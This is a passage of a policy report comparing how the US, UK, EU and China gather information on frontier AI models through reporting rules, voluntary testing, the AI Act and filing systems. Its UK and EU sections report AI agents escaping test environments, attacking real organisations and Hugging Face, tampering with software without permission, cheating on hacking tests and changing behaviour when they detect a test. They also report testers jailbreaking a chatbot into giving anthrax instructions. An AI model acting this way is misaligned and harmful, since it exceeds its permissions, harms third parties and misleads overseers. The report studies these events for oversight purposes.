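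The high threshold would have missed strong models that needed less compute, such as DeepSeek's. A developer could also have divided its training among several providers, so that none saw enough of it to know that a report was due. Or it could have used an American front company, since providers would have had to verify identities only where a customer or one of its owners was foreign. In 2021, some commenters on the identity checks had already predicted that skilled hackers would evade them. The rule also would not have revealed distillation itself, because querying a model to copy it does not involve renting computers.

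The rule was also broad in ways that had little to do with AI. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* warned that the rule might burden small firms by covering companies that offer narrow services, such as looking up internet addresses. It also found the definition of a large AI model too general. BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, and that verifying new customers would cost them a total of between about $78,000 and $71.5 million a year. It couldn't estimate the number of foreign resellers because only the cloud companies knew. This uncertainty weakens BIS's case on cost, but it also shows how little the government knew about who was using American computers.

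### What was left after January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order before Commerce had finalised either rule. This removed the instruction on which the September 2024 rule was based. The January 2024 survey is the only compulsory collection of information that BIS is known to have carried out under the order.

The cloud rule lost only part of its legal basis. A presidential notice published in the Federal Register in March 2025 marks Executive Order 14110 as revoked, but not Trump's 2021 order. Commerce therefore still had authority to require identity checks, but was no longer instructed to collect reports on AI training. That month, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed.

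For a few months, a stricter measure seemed likely to replace the cloud rule. According to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster*, the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 would have treated some cloud services for Chinese developers as unauthorised exports of AI models. That would have blocked many of the transactions that the cloud rule would only have required companies to report. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped this rule too, which appears to have reopened the gap. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes a BIS policy statement from the same month on how export controls may apply to chips used to train AI models. Companies can learn from such guidance what the law might forbid, but it doesn't give officials a list of foreign training runs.

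### CAISI and the testing agreements

The Biden administration had also set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI. According to his statement, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* (2025) adds that CAISI would help the government assess American and foreign systems and understand their effect on national competitiveness.

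The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 confirmed this work on foreign systems and international competition. A January briefing paper from the House Science Committee (2026) described CAISI as testing the most advanced American and foreign models. CAISI does not need a foreign developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download, which is how it evaluated DeepSeek and Kimi.

CAISI needs permission to test unreleased American models. The AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, while the reporting duty was still in force. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. It also names Chris Fall as CAISI's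 newly appointed director.

CAISI can test models both before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may also supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, so testers who see only the refusal learn how good the safeguards are, but not what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the weights.

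The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found two weaknesses in the original agreements. They did not require anyone to publish information about the testing, and they did not include every frontier developer. The additions of May 2026 partly fixed the second weakness, though Meta was still not among the five companies. CAISI's small budget also limits how much testing it can do under any agreement.

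### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the announcement as one reason the Trump administration, which had opposed AI regulation, began to support some safety measures.

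Officials drafted an order that would reportedly have asked developers to share their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. The White House withdrew it on 21 May. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says Trump was reportedly worried about slowing American companies in their competition with Chinese ones. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

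The final text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs security agencies to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which the developer and the government can choose together. These partners might include companies that run power grids or banks, which could use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before the public, including criminals, can use it.

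This threshold depends on what a model can do, so it would cover a dangerous model that took little compute to train. But the order sets up tests only for hacking, and outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible because it is classified. The government also sees an unreleased model only if its developer chooses to share it.

Other parts of the order tell agencies to use the preparation time to improve the defences of federal computers and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The order also tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Most of these tasks had a 30-day deadline, which suggests that officials expected other models to be able to do the same soon.

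The order forbids using its framework to require licences or approval for new models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) concludes that the administration wanted to see what advanced models could do without having to approve their release, an arrangement that suits industry better. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the framework still has mandatory implications. It seems plausible that a company that skipped an official security test would have trouble explaining this to a government customer, or to a court after an accident.

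### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, three major proposals for compulsory oversight were pending in Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ mainly in how much power the regulator would have. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, the kind of requirement that Trump's order disclaims.

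The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as Barnett suggests. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and let the government demand limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time the models that prompted them would be several generations old.

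### Compulsory reports and voluntary tests compared

| Scheme | Who supplies information | What the government gets | When | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | Americans with very large training runs or clusters | Plans, security measures, companies' own test results | Up to six months before training | Never took effect |
| Cloud rule | US cloud companies | Identity of the foreign customer, size and dates of the training run | Within 15 days of the transaction | Never took effect |
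| CAISI agreements | Five American companies | Access for the government's own tests | Before and after release | Operating |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part | Access to models with strong hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | In force |

The compulsory rules had better coverage because they would have applied even to companies that officials had never heard of or that disliked dealing with the government. The voluntary agreements cover companies already known to be at the frontier. The greater loss is information about foreign companies, because without the cloud rule the government has no regular way to learn from American suppliers that one is training a large model. CAISI can test a Chinese model thoroughly, but only after its developer has released it.

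Testing reveals more about the models than the compulsory reports would have. BIS would have relied on the companies' own red-team results, and a company that had done little testing would have had little to report. CAISI's staff can choose their own tests and run them on a model without its safeguards. But officials cannot learn from a test result how much hardware a company owns or what it plans to train next, which would give them the earliest warning.

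The voluntary agreements have also lasted longer, even though either side can abandon them. They survived a change of president with some renegotiation, while the duty to report ended on the new president's first day. This is probably because Biden had imposed the duty by executive order, which the next president could cancel with a signature. A duty set by an act of Congress would be harder to remove, but also harder to correct if it soon stopped matching the most capable models, as the 10^26 threshold did.

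## The United Kingdom: testing models built in other countries

The British government has relied on voluntary testing from the start. American companies build most of the models it worries about, so it has less influence over developers than the US government does. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has an American owner. British officials depend on these companies for early access and, as they learned in September 2026, on the White House.

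### From the Foundation Model Taskforce to UK AISI

Ministers announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to speed up Britain's own work on general-purpose models, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. By the time the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair, the emphasis had moved to safety research. The government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* compares the taskforce to the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which had unusual freedom to make its own decisions.

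In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute. It became the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its founders did not want sudden advances in AI to take the country by surprise. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments could test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge.

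The institute had about 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile. They came from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute's government funding was £360 million (about $480 million), presumably for several years, since that is more than five times what it was due to receive for 2026. It pays staff below the senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and many of its staff gave up much higher pay at AI companies.

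Biden made reporting compulsory in the week of the Bletchley summit, but Sunak did not, partly because British officials thought they had to understand the technology better before they could write good rules. Ministers have also preferred to regulate AI where people use it. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the technology minister Feryal Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. A reporting duty would also have been hard to enforce on companies training models in California. Keir Starmer's Labour government later promised wider legislation, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no movement towards it under Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham.

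### How the institute gets access to models

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised before the Bletchley summit to let the government's AI institute test their latest models before release. The government institute began testing within a few months and had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. It tested some jointly with its American counterpart, including OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

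Testers usually work through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. They sometimes get access before the public does, or get a version with different safeguards. They often cannot train the model further, and the developer doesn't tell them how it built the model. So the institute can find out that a model is good at hacking, but it learns little about the developer's hardware or next training run.

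The Star describes one test of safeguards, in which four testers asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The testers pass such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. According to techUK (2024), a trade association, the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and does not certify any model as safe.

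How much testers can learn also depends on how long they have. Before a release, outside testers may get more than 20 working days with a model, less than a week, or no time at all. In a few days they can run existing tests, but they can hardly design new ones for an unexpected ability. The institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview just six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model.

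A company that refuses the institute access breaks a promise but not the law. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, the first time that had happened with a major model. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that British officials feared a wider shift towards protectionism among American AI companies.

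Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official says the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models.

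The White House seems to have asked for a delay rather than a ban, but even a short delay can mean that the institute tests a model only after its release. The institute can still study a public model as an ordinary customer would, with the public safeguards in place. It could not do even that with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered the model only to organisations in the United States. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told MPs that it had tested another leading model, GPT-6 Astra, before release.

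On 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid breaking the order, which Washington later relaxed. Four days after the order, a minister in a House of Lords debate cited the AI Security Institute's early access to Mythos and Fable as evidence that Britain took AI security seriously. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies (IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*).

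Outsiders can't easily check such statements. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given the institute early access to their most recent models. Narayan replied in writing that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing. The report covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. The tests included automatically graded questions, long written tasks such as laboratory plans, simulated computer networks for models to break into, and studies of how much a model helps people. Testers usually ran each task ten times per model. Most of the charts show the best result any model had achieved by a given date, without naming models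 or companies.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | Below PhD-level experts (2022) | Up to 60% above the experts' score (2025) |
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% solved (late 2023) | 50% solved (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved (mid-2025) |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% solved (early 2023) | Over 60% solved (summer 2025) |
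| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a different system released six months later |

The human experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%. A high score shows knowledge, but a government also needs to know whether that knowledge helps an amateur. The institute asked people without expertise to write laboratory plans for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with a model would have. Models were still poor at some other tasks, such as designing a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish.

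The institute measured the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete half the time, based on how long an expert would need. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, using a stricter success rate of 80%. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold under the earlier estimate.

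Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, so the set could no longer measure how good they were. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six out of ten attempts. The attack would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Only months earlier, the institute had written that models struggled with multi-stage attacks. The tests did not establish how the models would do against a company actively defending itself.

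The self-replication tasks include passing a bank's identity checks and renting computing power. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but badly at the later steps of copying themselves and staying in place. The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of its tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found none, though in a few cases models detected the test and changed their behaviour.

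Testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. The jump from 10 minutes to 7 hours in the table is the best case, because companies defend against biological misuse more carefully than against most other dangers. More capable models were barely harder to break. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks.

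The capability scores may be too low. When the AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the tools around one model, the model's hacking score rose by nearly 10 percentage points. But in July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking tests, which could make some scores too high. The institute had planned regular editions of the report, but by late November 2026 its blog still listed only the first. It has published newer results as separate posts, including a July 2026 study of hacking by open-weight models and a joint test with CAISI of Kimi K3.

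### How results reach the people who must prepare

In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies until that report came out. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont (2025), the institute's director at the time, describes exercises and briefings in which security agencies and other departments planned for new AI abilities and practised working together in a crisis.

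Within about a week of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, ministers cited the institute's findings in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. They wrote that the model was substantially better at attacking computers than any the institute had tested before, and that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months instead of every eight. The doubling claim was a simplification, since the estimates came only from the length of hacking tasks in the institute's own tests. The institute also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, on how defenders could use such models.

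MPs have found it harder to get information. On 7 September 2026, Liam Byrne complained to de Zoete that the committee had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier, and that the institute had finally offered a date when Parliament was not sitting (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

### What other countries can learn from Britain

Britain also shares testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain has coordinated the network since December 2025. A minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) said the network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya.

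In a joint exercise published in July 2025, members tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using other software. They looked at fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information, mainly to improve the tests. Members met in Seoul a year later to continue agreeing on good practice.

A country without its own institute can use the network's published methods and Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. With enough staff and chips, it could test any open-weight model. But it would still lack early access to closed models, which companies grant to particular governments. The British institute also shares its private results only with certain agencies and companies.

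Such a country may get more from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The British institute coordinated the interim version in May 2024. More than 100 experts worked on the second full edition, the International AI Safety Report (2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. The 2026 edition reports, for instance, that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Officials who disagree about regulation can all use the report, because neither it nor its panel endorses any policy.

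A yearly review is too slow to warn anyone about a particular model. The second edition came out in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Bengio's team also publishes shorter updates, such as one on safeguards and risk management (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025), but these also depend on what developers and testers have made public.

### Testing without legal powers

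In September 2026 two parliamentary committees called for a law on AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* pointed out that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block them. The committee responsible for business and science listed ten weaknesses, including the lack of any legal right to examine models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, this committee wants a separate regulator that could demand independent checks, pause dangerous training and prohibit a release. UK AISI would supply the technical evidence. Keeping the regulator separate from UK AISI may help the institute's testers, since companies have less to fear from testers who cannot punish them.

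A law would help most against a reluctant company, which would have to accept testing or leave the British market. It would help much less when the American government wants a model kept in the United States. The European Union already has legal powers over AI developers, but in September its cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 and not Mythos 5.1, which stayed in the United States. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* had raised this problem in July. Narayan has said that ministers would consider legislation if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public.

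Companies also see many of the results before anyone else. This is sensible for flaws they can fix, and Beaumont says joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic has found dozens of these. But the Trends Report does not name the model whose safeguards failed after ten minutes, so a hospital choosing a model cannot use the report to identify it. Testers who need companies to invite them back also have a reason to be tactful in public. Still, the institute sometimes publishes unwelcome findings about a named model. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered without permission with software that others rely on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

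The tests can be dangerous too. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* describes a hacking exercise of 28 July 2026 that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Most of it came from Mythos 5 and the rest from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The institute disclosed the incident and tightened its security. The regulator that MPs want would have the power to pause high-risk testing, and there is a good case for applying it to the government's own testers.

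## The European Union and China: registering models offered to the public

The British institute can test a foreign model only if the developer agrees or has already released it. The European Union and China get their information by imposing duties on any company that offers a model to people there, even if the company trained it elsewhere. The strictest parts of the EU's AI Act apply to a few very capable models that might cause large-scale harm. China's rules cover any chatbot or image generator that might influence public opinion, so Chinese officials hear about far more products, most of them probably much less capable than the leading models.

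### Which models the EU law covers

The AI Act relies on two thresholds of training compute. Under guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The company responsible for the model, which the law calls the provider, must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build it into products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

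The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of such risks, including cyberattacks, AI acting outside human control, and help with chemical or biological weapons. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, look for ways they could be misused, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against intruders.

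Biden's reporting threshold was ten times higher than the European one, so GPT-4 fell below it but is well above the European threshold. Any 2026 Claude model that took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train would also fall between the two. The European threshold misses some strong models, such as DeepSeek-V3, whose estimated training compute is below it. The European Commission says the threshold is under review.

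The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk without relying on the compute presumption, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent scientists. This helps with capable models trained with little compute, but only after someone has noticed them.

### The duty to notify the Commission

*Article 52*, the European Commission's official copy of the relevant part of the Act, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers can know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold.

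GPT-4's training shows how early that could be. On the figures used earlier, 25,000 chips performed about 2.5 × 10^18 useful operations a second between them, so the model would have crossed the threshold after

10^25 ÷ (2.5 × 10^18) = 4 million seconds,

or about 46 days, roughly halfway through training. But OpenAI would have known this from its plans before the first day. If it had planned to sell the model in Europe under today's rules, the two weeks could have started then, and the Commission might have heard of GPT-4 months before the public.

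The rule may not work this way in practice. The Commission had promised to clarify how providers' duties apply during development, before a model goes on the market, but the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found no significant explanation in the final guidelines.

The notice can be short. It must show that the model meets the condition, which for the compute threshold means giving evidence of the number of operations. The American reporting rule would have required much more at this stage. In the EU, a provider can also argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects those arguments, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

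The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, leaving out trade secrets. It does not appear to have published one yet. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says the AI Office, the department in charge of these rules, has received information from providers since August 2025, but doesn't name the providers.

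Outsiders can see who has signed the code of practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has refused to sign any of it, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not listed.

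A company that does not sign still has to obey the law, and some Chinese developers probably have models they must notify the Commission about. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold. If those models are on sale in Europe, the Commission should have a notice for each one, but the public has no way to check whether it does.

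### Foreign developers and open weights

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before putting a general-purpose model on the market. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the representative checks that the provider is complying, keeps copies of its documents and deals with the authorities. This gives European officials a contact for companies where they might otherwise have none, such as a startup in Beijing.

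A developer can also come under the law without selling anything in Europe. For example, a Chinese company might offer a model only in Asia, and a French firm might build it into a medical assistant for French hospitals. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the model then counts as being on the EU market, and the Chinese company counts as its provider. If the Chinese company had explicitly excluded use in the EU, the French firm would be the provider instead. Either way, one of the two companies is responsible for the model. But the French firm may know only what the Chinese company published about the model's training, so it may be unable to tell the Commission how much compute was used.

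Developers who publish a model's weights remain subject to the law. Some open-source models are exempt from part of the documentation, but according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a report on the start of enforcement, the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data.

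People who modify an open model mostly escape these duties, because they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, more than many companies could afford. Training a downloaded model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of this, so the Commission would not hear about one of the most worrying changes.

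### What the Commission has done with its powers

Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Sources differ on the penalty for refusing to answer questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the same maximum, while Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

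The Commission sent its first formal requests for information before the end of August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that roughly ten developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and roughly 20 companies had received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

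At first the Commission did not name the recipients. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to the news agency dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission can thus put binding questions to a Chinese developer, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI can do. It is less clear what happens if the developer ignores them. A company that earns money in Europe risks losing that income, but if it has only published weights there, the Commission cannot recall the copies.

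The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic show what these powers can obtain from a company that cooperates. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests in which it was not supposed to have internet access. The Commission sent each company two requests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. It received the answers on 24 November.

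That was four months after OpenAI's disclosure, and both companies had since released newer models. The Commission was also asking about events the companies had already made public. The law requires developers to report serious incidents, but there is no public sign that the Commission knew of these events before the companies disclosed them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month, or possibly in January.

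The companies may argue that the law does not apply, because it exempts some research and development and the models were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a compromise offered by a Commission official, under which the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, officials gain the right to ask about a dangerous test only after it has gone wrong. That is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify during training and with providers' duty to assess risks that arise during development.

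So far the Commission has mostly relied on companies' written replies to its questions. It could evaluate a model itself if the answers were inadequate, but Virkkunen admits that advanced models are increasingly difficult to assess. The Commission sent guidance with its questions on how outside evaluators should assess them. It also has one independent source of information, a confidential channel run by the AI Office through which people who work with AI companies can report violations. They may mention things that a company's lawyers would leave out.

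Some critics want the Commission to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, said in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also has to consider how Washington will react. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face consequences.

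### China's filing system

China's interim rules, in force since August 2023, require companies to file generative AI services with the authorities and have them assessed if the services can influence public opinion or mobilise people. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) describes obligations on security, data protection and content, including respect for "core socialist values". A government concerned mainly with dangerous abilities would design a different assessment, because a model can be very good at hacking without producing politically sensitive content.

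The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, runs the system with its local offices. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, describe two separate filings. A company files its algorithm with the central CAC, under older rules that also cover traditional AI, and its generative service with the provincial office. A company that only connects its app to a model someone else has already filed has the lighter duty of registering the app locally.

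The Cyberspace Administration of China regularly publishes lists of the services that have completed the process. According to its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had been filed and 955 apps or features had been registered by the end of October 2026.

| Date | Filed services | Registered apps and features |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | – |
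| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The earliest figures come from *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025), and those for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Filings are for services, so one company can have several, and a writing assistant on a phone counts the same as DeepSeek's chatbot. The total therefore doesn't show how many Chinese models exist or how many companies can build one.

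The lists are more useful for following particular companies. In September 2026, for instance, the CAC announced that the phone makers Honor and Xiaomi and the AI developer StepFun had filed AI services that run on phones (etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026)). Foreign companies file too. In November, a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reported that Apple had completed a filing to extend its AI service to tablets and laptops.

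Apps already on the market must also display the name and filing number of the filed model they use, according to Digital Policy Alert. An analyst could record these names across China's most popular apps to see whose models Chinese companies rely on, which would be better evidence of adoption than the totals. But the notices do not cover how capable a model is or how much compute was used to train it, so a foreign government still has to test the model or estimate its capability and training compute.

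### Chinese testing of domestic and foreign models

The filing system gives Chinese officials little information about the most capable American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models to the public in China and so have nothing to file. Other Chinese bodies, with varying ties to the government, compare foreign models with domestic ones. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing outside the government, monitors the risks of frontier models from several countries. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, also tests AI systems. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute.

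These bodies can study open-weight models as freely as CAISI can. They have a harder time studying closed American models, because the developers try to block Chinese users and have no agreement to give Chinese testers early access.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The ministries would ban exports of some, including certain tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The licence requirement for large models drew the most attention. It would cover weights, source code and training methods.

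According to ChinaTalk, a model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten in public evaluations.

No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold. Four had passed the second, among them Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Parameter count identifies the strongest Chinese models better than compute does, because many developers there use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only a small part of the model's network for any given task. Such a model needs much less compute to train than its size would suggest. However, a developer could avoid the second threshold by stopping just short of two trillion parameters.

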